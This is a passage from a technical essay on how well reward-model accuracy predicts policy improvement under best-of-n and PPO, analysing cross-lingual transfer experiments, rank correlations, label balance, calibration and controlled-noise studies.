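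At the 2019 machine translation competition, the leading automatic metrics had correlations with human scores as high as 0.9 across all the translation systems. With only the best four systems, the correlation moved towards zero or became negative for seven of 18 language pairs. Mathur and colleagues tested whether the metrics fail on good translations by calculating the correlation for every group of four systems with neighbouring ranks. For German-to-English translation, the metric BLEU had a correlation of 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth. The researchers found no consistent trend with quality, so they attributed the low values to comparing small groups of systems that were too close in quality.

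Similar shifts occur when researchers rank language models as judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on several benchmarks, using a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. The judges' scores spanned 13.5 percentage points on MT-Bench and 60.4 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and nineteenth on JudgeBench. The rankings differ partly because small differences in score decide many places on MT-Bench, and partly because the benchmarks measure different qualities.

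A high correlation between accuracy and policy performance across very good and very bad reward models may be little help to a developer who has already ruled out the bad ones. A low correlation among similar reward models doesn't show that accuracy would fail to detect a terrible one.

### Outliers

A single unusual item can create a correlation or hide one. In the 2019 translation data, the metric YiSi-2 had an r of 0.92 with human scores over 22 English-to-German systems. When Mathur and colleagues removed two outliers, r fell to −0.01. YiSi-2 had correctly given one very bad system a low score, which made it look reliable for the other systems too. For English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave a bad system a very high score, which produced an r of −0.77. Without that system, r was 0.13.

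Using ranks limits how much one very bad system can affect the correlation, because it can't rank lower than last. But with six systems, each is still in a third of the pairs that τ compares. Removing the English reward model raises τ for the German policy from 0.07 to 0.60 and r from 0.01 to 0.73.

The outlier rule that Mathur and colleagues use does not justify dismissing English as an exception and concluding that accuracy works. They remove a system only if its human score is more than 2.5 robust standard deviations from the median, and the English reward model's win rate is only 1.1 from the median of the six. English stands out because its accuracy and win rate disagree. Mathur and colleagues advise against removing items for that reason, since such items show where a metric goes wrong. Removing English would also exclude the reward model that the developer should have chosen.

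### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect predictor of a policy's quality would not reach a τ of 1 if the win rates contained errors. The highest τ it could reach is called the noise ceiling, and an observed τ is easier to interpret when compared with that ceiling.

Some of the noise comes from testing on a limited number of examples. *BenchBrowser* (2026) estimates the resulting ceiling on τ by drawing random subsamples from a benchmark and comparing the model ranking on each subsample with the ranking on the full benchmark. *STRABLE* (2026) derives the expected τ between two independent benchmarks of the same size and finds that disagreement eventually falls exponentially as the benchmarks grow, at a rate that depends on the two models hardest to tell apart.

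Accuracy has the same problem. With 1,250 ratings, an accuracy near 67% has a margin of error of about ±2.6 points, and the Spanish, Turkish and Russian reward models are within 0.9 points of each other. Their order might well change with another set of ratings, although the error in comparing them is somewhat smaller because they all scored the same summaries.

More examples don't help when the judges have different preferences. The 78% agreement between PaLM-2-L and GPT-4 on the order of summarisation reward models corresponds to a τ of 0.56. If each judge made independent errors, a perfect predictor would have a τ of about √0.56, or 0.75, with either of them. If the judges share some errors, the highest τ that a predictor of human judgements could reach would be lower, but it would have to be far lower to explain an average τ of 0.1.

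For the German policy, the two judges' rankings agree on 13 of the 15 pairs. Accuracy also has a τ of 1/15 with GPT-4's win rates, but the selection loss from relying on accuracy is 7.7 points instead of 4.1, because the Turkish reward model ranks first in GPT-4's judgments, at 56.7%, and the German one ranks fourth, at 49.0%.

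## Three measures from the training task, compared with the transfer results

Wu and colleagues tested whether a developer could pick the best source language before aligning any policy. They tried three measures from the reward models' training task: in-language accuracy, the overfitting gap (the difference between a reward model's performance on training and validation data), and cross-language accuracy, such as how well the Turkish reward model predicts ratings of German summaries. None of these measures ranked the source languages in the same order as the win rates did.

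These are the accuracies of the six summarisation reward models on held-out ratings, in per cent. Rows are source languages, columns are the languages of the rated summaries, and bold marks in-language accuracy.

| Reward model | German | English | Spanish | Russian | Turkish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | **71.0** | 64.8 | 68.0 | 67.9 | 67.5 | 67.7 |
| English | 62.2 | **67.4** | 67.9 | 66.3 | 66.5 | 70.8 |
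| Spanish | 67.4 | 62.7 | **72.3** | 69.7 | 71.4 | 65.2 |
| Russian | 66.5 | 61.3 | 65.4 | **65.7** | 66.5 | 63.6 |
| Turkish | 66.8 | 64.6 | 68.5 | 69.1 | **73.2** | 68.7 |
| Vietnamese | 63.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 | 66.5 | 67.8 | **71.3** |

In five of the six test languages, the most accurate reward model is the one trained in that language. The exception is Russian, where the Russian reward model is the least accurate. Accuracy averages 70.2% when reward models are tested in their training language and 66.7% when they are tested in another.

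Reward models were little or no better at aligning policies in their own language than in other languages, so their higher accuracy in their own language carried over little, if at all. Under best-of-64 with PaLM-2-L as the judge, the average win rate was practically the same within and across languages. With GPT-4 as the judge, or with PPO in place of best-of-64, reward models did only 0.1 to 0.6 points better in their own language. Every language appears equally often as source and as target in both averages, so an unusually good source or an easy target can't explain the result.

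The τ values, averages and selection losses below are recalculated from Wu and colleagues' accuracies and win rates, except for the average τ of 0.1 between cross-language accuracy and win rate, which is the published figure. In the recalculated τ values, a tie counts as neither agreement nor disagreement. Using τ-b instead would change the averages by only about 0.01.

### In-language accuracy

The Turkish reward model has the highest in-language accuracy, at 73.2%, followed by the Spanish, Vietnamese, German, English and Russian ones. A developer who relied on this order would choose Turkish and rank English second to last. But with PaLM-2-L as the judge, English was the best source for all six policies under best-of-64. Its average win rate was 63.2%, compared with 59.1% for Turkish. Choosing Turkish instead of English would have lowered the average win rate by 4.0 points, and choosing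 at random would have lowered it by 4.4.

The Russian reward model has both the lowest in-language accuracy and the lowest average win rate. Across all six reward models, though, τ between the two measures is 0.07.

The comparison also puts accuracy at a slight disadvantage, because each percentage comes from a different set of ratings, and some sets contain a much larger share of good summaries than others.

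In ordinary classification tasks, a model's performance in the language it was trained on (the source language) can help predict how well it transfers to other languages. *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) tested four models on labelling the sentences of research papers and found that transfer correlated with performance in the source language. Japanese and English were consistently good sources, while French and Russian were among the weakest.

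Wu and colleagues' reward models behave similarly when the task is still to predict ratings. Their in-language accuracy correlates with their average accuracy on the other five languages (τ = 0.73). The ability to predict ratings therefore transfers, and the models keep roughly the same ranking. But in-language accuracy does not predict how much a reward model improves a policy.

### The overfitting gap

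A reward model that does much better on its training data than on new data has probably memorised details of the training examples, and those details should be of little use in another language. One might therefore expect a reward model with a small gap between the two to transfer well. The languages, ranked from smallest gap to largest, are Russian, German, English, Turkish, Vietnamese and Spanish. Wu and colleagues got the same order whether they measured the gap in loss or in accuracy.

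Russian has the smallest gap but was the worst source. Its gap is probably small because the reward model learned little, so it does about equally badly on old and new data. The model's low accuracy fits this explanation. Over all six languages, τ between a small gap and a high average win rate is 0.07.

Without Russian, τ rises to 0.6, which might suggest that the overfitting gap works and that Russian is a special case. After all, it is the only one of the six languages that doesn't use the Latin alphabet. But there are several reasons not to trust the higher figure:

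- Five items in random order reach a τ of at least 0.6 about 12% of the time, and the chance is higher for someone who can pick which of six items to leave out.
- Leaving out any other language gives a τ of 0 or −0.2.
- The only reason to single out Russian is that it contradicts the hypothesis, and a developer would most need a warning about exactly this reward model.
- The agreement depends on the judge. With GPT-4 judging the same best-of-64 outputs, τ without Russian is 0. For PPO it is 0.4 with PaLM-2-L and −0.4 with GPT-4.

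A fair test of the idea that the gap works among languages with the same script would need new languages.

### Accuracy in the target language

Cross-language accuracy should be the best of the three measures, because it tests each reward model in the language where the developer will use it and compares all the candidates on the same ratings. The source language that scores best can also differ from one target language to another.

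The next table compares it with the best-of-64 win rates judged by PaLM-2-L. Selection loss is in points of win rate. The English reward model was always the best.

| Policy | Most accurate reward model | τ | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | German | 0.07 | 4.1 |
| English | English | 0.33 | 0.0 |
| Spanish | Spanish | −0.20 | 3.7 |
| Russian | Spanish | 0.07 | 4.7 |
| Turkish | Turkish | −0.13 | 6.8 |
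| Vietnamese | Vietnamese | 0.47 | 5.1 |

The average τ is 0.10, which matches the published figure. The highest value, 0.47 for Vietnamese, is well below the 0.73 needed for statistical significance with six items. The average selection loss is 4.1 points, compared with 4.4 for a random choice, so the testing would have gained a developer about a third of a point.

Much of the disagreement comes from the English reward model. It ranks last or second to last in accuracy on German, Spanish, Russian and Turkish summaries (tied with the Russian model on Turkish), yet it aligned all four policies best. Leaving it out raises the average τ only to 0.27.

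The table also includes the reward model trained in the target language, but many developers won't have ratings in that language and will have to choose among the other five. Among those five, the average τ is 0.05, ranging from −0.4 for the Russian policy to 0.8 for the Vietnamese one. Choosing the most accurate of the five loses 3.8 points on average, and choosing at random loses 3.9.

Measuring cross-language accuracy also requires some ratings in the target language. A test set can be smaller than a training set (Wu and colleagues' had between 1,096 and 2,071 ratings per language), but the purpose of transfer was to avoid collecting such ratings.

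### Other judges

The win rates come from the judgments of a language model, PaLM-2-L, whose errors might explain the low agreement. It did reasonably well when Wu and colleagues tested it on pairs of summaries that people had already rated, picking the higher-rated summary 73.0% to 78.2% of the time, depending on the language.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the average τ between cross-language accuracy and win rate under best-of-64 is 0.14, with values from 0.07 to 0.27 across the six policies. Choosing a reward model by accuracy loses 3.7 points on average, compared with 4.3 for choosing at random.

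When GPT-4 is the judge, the Turkish reward model, which has the highest in-language accuracy, also has the highest average win rate, half a point above the English one. A developer who went by in-language accuracy would therefore have chosen the best source, and the τ for in-language accuracy rises to 0.33. Turkish falls short of the best source only when PaLM-2-L is the judge. Cross-language accuracy agrees only weakly with win rates under both judges.

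Disagreement between the judges doesn't explain accuracy's low correlation with their rankings either. Their rankings have a τ of 0.56 with each other, far higher than the τ between accuracy and either judge's ranking.

The human judgments are the most direct check, although they are few and cover only English and Spanish policies. Over the four sets of results (best-of-64 and PPO in each language), the average τ between cross-language accuracy and the human win rates is 0.07. The average τ with the human win rates is 0.32 for PaLM-2-L's win rates and 0.47 for GPT-4's. The human rankings are noisy, but the two language models' win rates match them much better than accuracy does.

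Later research gives some reason to worry about multilingual LLM judges. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) had five models judge the same content across 25 languages. They measured the consistency of the verdicts with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The average was about 0.3. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) repeats this figure in its review of how studies have validated such judges, and lists at least one study that did no human evaluation of its judge.

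A kappa of 0.3 can make a model seem less consistent than it is. Fu and Liu asked the models to judge reference answers, which were all meant to be correct. On one question-answering dataset, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of them, so its verdicts in any two languages must have matched at least 95% of the time on average. Its kappa was only 0.14 because nearly all of that agreement would be expected by chance. For summaries, GPT-4o was truly inconsistent. It accepted 65.6% and had a kappa of 0.54, which works out to the same verdict in two languages about 79% of the time.

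A judge may be stricter in one language than in another, for example in Turkish than in German. This matters less for choosing a source language, because all six reward models for a given policy are compared on summaries in the same language, and the judge is equally strict with all of them. It matters more for comparisons between target languages.

### Dialogue

In dialogue, accuracy predicted the transfer results much better. The percentages below show accuracy on held-out comparisons before the slash and the best-of-64 win rate, as judged by PaLM-2-L, after it.

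| Reward model | English | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68.4 / 62.9 | 68.4 / 65.0 | 76.3 / 59.6 |
| Spanish | 65.4 / 59.1 | 67.8 / 62.4 | 77.0 / 57.6 |
| Russian | 56.6 / 53.4 | 63.5 / 54.3 | 64.4 / 52.5 |

For the English and Spanish policies, the two orders are identical, so τ is 1. For the Russian policy, τ is 0.33 because the Spanish reward model ranks above the English one on accuracy, though it got only one more of the 135 Russian test comparisons right. The average τ is 0.78. GPT-4's win rates give the same order of sources for every policy, so the result doesn't depend on which language model is the judge.

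The Russian reward model accounts for most of this. It had far less training data than the other two, was 4 to 13 points less accurate, and was the worst source for all three policies. Accuracy seems useful for identifying a reward model that is clearly weak because it had too little data.

The experiment provides less evidence about how to choose between two decent reward models. The English and Spanish reward models were close in accuracy, and the human judges ranked them in the opposite order from the language models, though on few comparisons. Two rankings of three items would also match by chance one time in six. The three columns are not independent tests, because they share the same reward models.

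A reward model did not need high accuracy to be useful, either. Wu and colleagues also tested a length baseline, which always picks the longer reply or always the shorter one, whichever had worked better on the training data. It was right 66.1% of the time in English, 68.1% in Spanish and 71.1% in Russian. Five of the nine combinations in the table were less accurate than this baseline, including the Spanish reward model on Spanish replies, but all nine improved the policy.

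### Best-of-64 and PPO

Accuracy belongs to the reward model alone, while the win rate also depends on how the developer uses the reward model. These are the average win rates over the six summarisation policies with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Reward model | In-language accuracy (%) | Best-of-64 (%) | PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 73.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 |
| English | 67.4 | 61.9 | 59.0 |
| Spanish | 72.3 | 59.1 | 58.1 |
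| German | 71.0 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Russian | 65.7 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| Vietnamese | 71.3 | 55.6 | 61.0 |

Five of the reward models rank in the same order under both methods, but the Vietnamese one goes from last to first under PPO. Its last place means little because it is only 0.3 points behind the German one, but under PPO it leads by almost two points. It also rises from fifth to first in PaLM-2-L's judgments. In human judgments, it rises from fifth to first for the English policy and from last to third for the Spanish one.

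All five pairs that include the Vietnamese reward model reverse order between the two methods. A ranking by accuracy is the same for both methods, so it gets each of these pairs wrong under one of them. Any such fixed ranking can reach an average τ of at most 0.67 over the two methods.

Cross-language accuracy is far from that limit. Under PPO, its average τ with the win rates is 0.13 with PaLM-2-L as the judge and 0.29 with GPT-4. Part of the shortfall may be noise, since some training runs barely changed the policy. For example, the Russian policies moved so little from their SFT model that their win rates under GPT-4 were all between 50.0% and 52.5%. A ranking based on such small differences could easily change with new prompts.

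### Amount of data, language similarity and KL divergence

Wu and colleagues also looked for explanations outside the reward-modelling task. They ranked the source languages by the amount of text in each language in mT5's pretraining data, the number of example summaries used for supervised fine-tuning, and the number of ratings used for the reward model, then compared each ranking with the transfer results. None matched exactly, but some came closer than others. The next table gives τ between each measure and the average win rate.

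| Measure | Best-of-64, PaLM-2-L | Best-of-64, GPT-4 | PPO, PaLM-2-L | PPO, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-language accuracy | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Small overfitting gap | 0.07 | −0.20 | 0.07 | −0.60 |
| Pretraining text | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.33 | −0.47 |
| Summaries for SFT | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Summary ratings | 0.73 | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.07 |

The number of ratings fits the best-of-64 results fairly well, but the relationship disappears under PPO. The best-of-64 value of 0.73 would be statistically significant on its own, but it is the highest of 20 values in the table, and it would not be surprising for at least one to be that high by chance. English has far more ratings than any other language, which could well be why it was a good source. The other five have similar numbers, so the value also depends on tiny differences, such as Turkish's lead of 11 ratings over Vietnamese,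 which can't have made a noticeable difference.

Transfer was not consistently better between similar languages. Under PPO, for instance, Vietnamese was the best source for the English policy, although the two languages are unrelated.

For a systematic test, Wu and colleagues used the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), a database that describes languages by features of their sounds, words and grammar. For each feature, they tested whether win rates were higher when the source and target languages shared the same value than when they differed. Of 123 features, 4 were significant at the 5% level before correction for the number of tests, and none were after it. Chance alone would produce about 6 without the correction. Two of the four features concern sounds and the other two concern minor points of syntax, so Wu and colleagues regard the results as probably spurious.

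This test could have missed an effect of a few points, because it pools win rates from different policies, and those vary widely. Under best-of-64 with PaLM-2-L, the average win rate was 50.9% for the English policy and 66.5% for the Russian one, a larger difference than any between reward models for the same policy.

However, later studies of other kinds of training support the same conclusion. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* covered seven tasks and six models, and found that linguistic similarity did not predict how well worked examples in one language help in another. The alignment between the model's internal representations of the two languages was a better indicator. Dobler and colleagues trained policies with verifiable rewards and found that Bengali was the best source language for Chinese with two of their base models.

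The last candidate was the KL divergence between the trained policy and its SFT model. A policy that moves further usually earns more reward, so the divergence might explain why some reward models produced larger improvements. It can't explain the differences under best-of-64, because the usual estimate depends only on the number of samples and is about 3.2 for every combination. Under PPO, the divergence varied from 0.01 to 4.37. Wu and colleagues saw no clear correlation between it and the win rates judged by PaLM-2-L, for which the average τ over the six policies is 0.14. The average is 0.52 when GPT-4 is the judge, so their conclusion partly depends on the choice of judge.

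Even a strong correlation with KL divergence would be little help in choosing a reward model, because a developer can measure the divergence only after training the policy. By then, judging the policy's responses directly is a better test.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Wu and colleagues conclude that a reward model has to generalise to the target language on its original task before it can align a policy in that language, but that this generalisation alone doesn't determine how well it will align the policy.

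The "necessary" part of the claim rests mostly on a sound argument. If a reward model's scores had nothing to do with quality, best-of-64 would return a random sample from the SFT model, and the win rate would be 50%. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because every reward model generalised to some degree, with accuracy on another language's summaries never below 61.3%.

A second check by Wu and colleagues supports this. They assumed that policies aligned with a reward model in the same language produced better outputs than the SFT model. In most cases, reward models from other languages also scored the aligned policies' outputs higher than the SFT model's, and under PPO the difference grew as training went on. So the reward models could usually detect an improvement in a language for which they had no ratings, whatever their exact accuracy.

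The evidence for "not sufficient" is stronger. Reward models that all generalise can differ by 7 to 10 points in win rate for the same policy, and their accuracy barely predicts which will do best. The results from the six summarisation models don't rule out a moderate relationship, but a developer choosing among them by accuracy would have done little better than by choosing at random.

In Hong and colleagues' later comparison, accuracy was a better guide, except in Chinese, where the English reward model was more accurate on average but only tied with the Chinese one at aligning the policy. On Chinese chat prompts, the English reward models were 11 to 14 points less accurate than the Chinese ones, while on reasoning prompts they were 17 to 27 points more accurate. Hong and colleagues tested the policies on general instructions, which may be more like the chat prompts. If so, the chat score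 would have been a better warning than the average.

Low agreement also occurs outside transfer between languages. *Personalized RewardBench* found Spearman correlations of only 0.03 to 0.14 between reward models' accuracy on two earlier sets of personalised preferences and their results with best-of-n and PPO. Shang and colleagues modified accuracy to give more weight to the mistakes that do the most harm in policy-gradient training. Their versions usually correlated better with the quality of the trained policy than standard accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

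## What an accuracy score counts and what it leaves out

A reward model can raise its accuracy by guessing the more common label or by telling easy prompts from hard ones, but neither helps it choose between two responses to the same prompt. Accuracy also weights every mistake equally, although some mistakes ruin a policy and others have no effect on it.

### Label balance

Each rating in Wu and colleagues' data labels a summary good or bad. In Vietnamese, always guessing the more common label would be right 67.9% of the time. The Vietnamese reward model was right 71.3% of the time, only 3.4 points better. The Turkish reward model's accuracy was similar, at 73.2%, but always guessing the more common label in Turkish would be right only 56.2% of the time, so that model was 17 points better than guessing.

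The last column below corrects for this. In Turkish, guessing gets 43.8% of the ratings wrong and the reward model gets 26.8% wrong, so the reward model removes 39% of the errors.

| Language | Always guessing the common label (%) | Reward model's accuracy (%) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 56.2 | 73.2 | 39 |
| German | 52.9 | 71.0 | 38 |
| Spanish | 63.1 | 72.3 | 25 |
| Russian | 55.1 | 65.7 | 24 |
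| English | 59.5 | 67.4 | 20 |
| Vietnamese | 67.9 | 71.3 | 11 |

The correction moves the German reward model from fourth place to second and the Vietnamese one from third to last, but it hardly helps predict the win rates. Under best-of-64, τ with the average win rate rises from 0.07 to 0.20 when PaLM-2-L is the judge and from 0.33 to 0.47 when GPT-4 is. Each rise means that one more pair of reward models is in the right order. Under PPO with GPT-4 as the judge, the correction lowers τ from 0.47 to −0.20, because the Vietnamese reward model was the best source even though it is barely more accurate than guessing.

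Label balance also can't explain why cross-language accuracy predicted so little. All six reward models were scored against the same ratings in each target language, so subtracting the same baseline from their scores doesn't change their ranking.

A reward model can be less accurate than always guessing the most common label and still improve a policy. On Vietnamese ratings, the German, Spanish and Russian reward models were 67.7%, 65.2% and 63.6% accurate, all below that baseline. All three improved the Vietnamese summariser under best-of-64, with win rates of 56.3% to 60.4% according to PaLM-2-L. A scorer that always guessed the most common label would be more accurate but useless for choosing a summary, because it would give all 64 the same score.

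Pairwise data don't have this problem, because the tester can present the two responses in either order.

### Comparisons across prompts and within a prompt

Calculating accuracy on good-or-bad ratings requires a threshold. With the logistic function, the reward model predicts "good" when the reward is above zero. Accuracy therefore measures how often the rewards for summaries of many different articles fall on the correct side of that threshold. Best-of-n doesn't use the threshold and only compares summaries of the same article.

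Suppose there are 100 articles with four summaries each. Fifty articles are easy to summarise, and each has three good summaries. The other fifty are hard, and each has only one good summary.

- Reward model A looks only at the article. It gives every summary of an easy article a reward of 1 and every summary of a hard one −1. It is right about 75% of the ratings, while always guessing one label would be right about 50%. But it can't tell the four summaries of an article apart, so best-of-4 returns a random one, which is good half the time. The policy does equally well without it.
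- Reward model B gives every good summary a reward of 2 and every bad one a reward of 1. All its rewards are above zero, so it predicts that every summary is good and has an accuracy of 50%. Best-of-4 with this model returns a good summary every time.

If we add to every reward an amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, pointwise accuracy can change, but the response selected by best-of-n and the ideal result of policy-gradient training stay the same. In the earlier formula for the ideal policy, the extra factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ is the same for every response to the prompt, so normalizing the probabilities cancels it.

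The English reward model in the 2024 experiment might be an example of model B, since it came last in accuracy on German summaries but first in win rate. If English raters were stricter or more lenient than German ones, the model could have misclassified many German summaries while still ranking the summaries of each article well. This is only a guess, but someone could test it with the validation data, which include between 255 and 1,672 pairs of rated summaries of the same article in each language. Wu and colleagues used these pairs to check PaLM-2-L as a judge, but not the reward models.

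A larger experiment shows how much of a score's apparent quality can come from differences between prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all the responses, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Picking the response GPT-5 scored highest improved on a random pick by only 21% as much as a perfect choice would have.

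Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Based on these figures, about 0.41 of the overall correlation of 0.47 between the two sets of scores comes from agreement about which prompts had good responses, and only about 0.06 comes from agreement about which response to a prompt was better.

GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of the pairs were tied. On a set of 7,000 pairs, it achieved 21% of the possible improvement when it scored each response separately and 61% when Landesberg had it compare the two responses in each pair directly. Reward models that return a decimal number rarely produce ties, so ties should be a smaller problem for them.

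Some uses do need comparisons across prompts, such as keeping the best 30% of a large set of responses as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, trained reward models for this purpose on prompts with four rated responses each. One version learned both the average rating for each prompt and the differences between its responses, while another learned only the differences. At 1.7 billion parameters, the second version ranked more pairs within a prompt correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected from the whole set were rated 0.12 points lower on average than the first version's, on a scale from 0 to 4.

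For six existing reward models, they also subtracted from each score the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Within-prompt accuracy is therefore the better test for best-of-n and policy-gradient training, but a poor test for filtering data.

### The size and position of mistakes

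Even when every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, accuracy doesn't show which responses a reward model misranks. For example, five responses whose true quality is 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 form ten pairs.

| Reward model's ranking, best first | Pairs in the right order | Quality of the best-of-5 choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 1 |
| 5, 2, 1, 4, 3 | 6 of 10 | 5 |
| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 of 10 | 5 |

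The first two rankings are equally accurate, but one puts the worst response first and the other puts the best first. The third is less accurate than guessing but also puts the best response first.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If a developer divides every reward by ten, accuracy and best-of-n selection stay the same, but policy-gradient training with the same KL penalty changes. This affects the ideal policy in the same way as raising β from 0.1 to 1, which in the earlier two-response example lowered the better response's share from nearly 100% to 82%. The spread of the rewards can also affect how fast the policy learns.

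Some of a reward model's mistakes are harmless in policy-gradient training, and a few are useful. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy that could write one excellent response (true reward 1), one mediocre response (0.8), and several bad ones (−1). The policy was initially more likely to write the mediocre response than the excellent one. When they trained it on the true rewards, it favored the mediocre response for a long time before learning to write the excellent one. When they incorrectly gave the mediocre response −1, the policy learned to write the excellent one without that delay. The second set of rewards is less accurate because it no longer separates the mediocre response from the bad ones.

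One modified version of accuracy leaves out some harmless mistakes. If a reward model ranks a worse response above a better one but scores the worse response below the policy's average, the mistake isn't counted, because training generally won't make that response more common. In tests with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, the correlations between this modified accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4, and some were negative, so much of the difference between reward models remains unexplained.

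### An experiment with controlled mistakes

Real reward models differ in more than accuracy, which makes the effect of accuracy hard to isolate, and nobody knows the true reward. Wen and colleagues avoided both problems in a 2024 experiment. They trained ten reward models, all starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the same collection of about 112,000 preference pairs with some of the labels reversed. They then used each model in turn as the reference reward and the other nine as candidates, which gives 90 combinations.

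For each combination, the researchers measured accuracy on RewardBench, using the reference's verdicts as the correct answers. They then used the candidate to improve a policy, either with best-of-1,280 or with PPO without a KL penalty, and measured the result with the normalised drop ratio:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{candidate}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{reference}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

$J$ is the average reference reward of a policy's responses, and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The other two policies are optimised for the candidate and the reference, with identical settings. Suppose the starting policy earns 1.0, the candidate's policy earns 2.2 and the reference's policy earns 3.0. Their gains over the starting policy are 1.2 and 2.0, so the ratio is 1.2/2.0, or 0.6. A higher ratio is better, despite the name. A ratio of zero means the candidate brought no improvement, and a negative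 ratio means it made the policy worse.

Accuracy had these correlations with the ratio:

| Measure | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson's r | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The more accurate of two candidates therefore produced the better policy about 83% of the time under best-of-n and 73% of the time under PPO. Choosing the most accurate of the nine candidates worked better than choosing at random, which would give a mean reciprocal rank of 0.31. But candidates with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The PPO figure is also uncertain, because another analysis in the same paper, again without a KL penalty, gives a τ of 0.40.

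These values are much higher than the average τ of 0.1 in the transfer experiment. One likely reason is that Wen and colleagues used random label noise to make their reward models differ, which affects accuracy directly. Another is that the same reference model defined the correct answers and judged the policies, so no disagreement between raters and judges could weaken the relationship. The correlation was much lower when the researchers varied the amount of training data than when they varied the reward model's size and kept the data the same. They suggest that the models trained on different amounts of data were too similar in accuracy. Wu and colleagues' six summarisation models also differ mainly in their data and have similar accuracies.

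### How the choice of test data changes the result

Testing reward models on the policy's own responses did not consistently help. Wen and colleagues built test sets from the responses of four language models, including the one they were optimising. For PPO, that model's responses gave the highest Spearman correlation of the four, at 0.65, compared with 0.61 for RewardBench's original responses. For best-of-n, they gave the lowest, at 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the original responses.

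The quality of the responses mattered more. The researchers ranked many responses to each prompt by reference reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy best predicted policy performance when the better response in each pair came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from further down. For PPO, the most predictive pairs combined a response from near the top with one from the middle. Their explanation is that PPO changes the policy more aggressively, so its responses end up near the top of the ranking, where the reward model needs to be accurate.

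How well accuracy predicts a policy's results also depends on the prompts. Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the mathematics results, while accuracy on other categories had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34 with those results. Under PPO, the correlation between mathematics accuracy and mathematics results was only 0.15, perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes the policy's answers to others. Rewording some of the test prompts with GPT-4o made little difference for best-of-n, but for PPO the correlation fell steadily as the share of reworded prompts grew.

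Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the Spearman correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Chatterjee's ξ, calculated on the five responses, did slightly better, at 0.68 and 0.69. For the same total number of responses, having more responses per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew.

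However, an annotator needs more comparisons to rank five responses than to rank two. When the researchers simulated annotators who sometimes make mistakes and held the number of comparisons constant, extra responses still helped best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but did not significantly help PPO.

### Calibration error

A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people agree with its predictions, so people agree with its 80% predictions 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual frequency across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

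Accuracy ignores a reward model's confidence. Calibration error takes confidence into account, but in Wen and colleagues' experiment it correlated less with policy results than accuracy did. Its Spearman correlation was only 0.17 with the results of best-of-n and 0.06 with those of PPO, compared with 0.66 and 0.67 for accuracy on the same responses.

One reason for this weak result is that doubling every reward makes all the predictions more confident, which changes the calibration error but leaves every best-of-n choice the same. Another is that a reward model can be perfectly calibrated but useless. If it gives all responses the same reward, it predicts a 50% chance that each response in a pair is preferred, which matches the actual frequency when the pairs are in random order.

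Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) later found a closer connection between calibration and accuracy. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, they measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2 and found that the better-calibrated ones tended to be more accurate. The connection was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that a small slip can make a mathematical answer completely wrong, so confidence is a weaker guide to correctness there. They did not train policies, and they leave the question of how poor calibration affects policies to future work. The only direct evidence on that question so far is Wen and colleagues' result, which gives no reason to choose a reward model by its calibration.

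### What accuracy would predict if mistakes were random

Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect if a reward model's score were simply the true reward plus random noise:

$$r = r^* + z$$

The true reward $r^*$ and the noise $z$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$. Wen and colleagues calculated the resulting accuracy numerically, but it also has an exact formula.

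Take two random responses to a prompt. The difference between their true rewards has variance $2\sigma_r^2$. The difference between their scores has variance $2(\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2)$, because it also includes the noise. The covariance of the two differences is $2\sigma_r^2$, since the noise is independent of the true reward. Their correlation ρ therefore satisfies

$$\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$$

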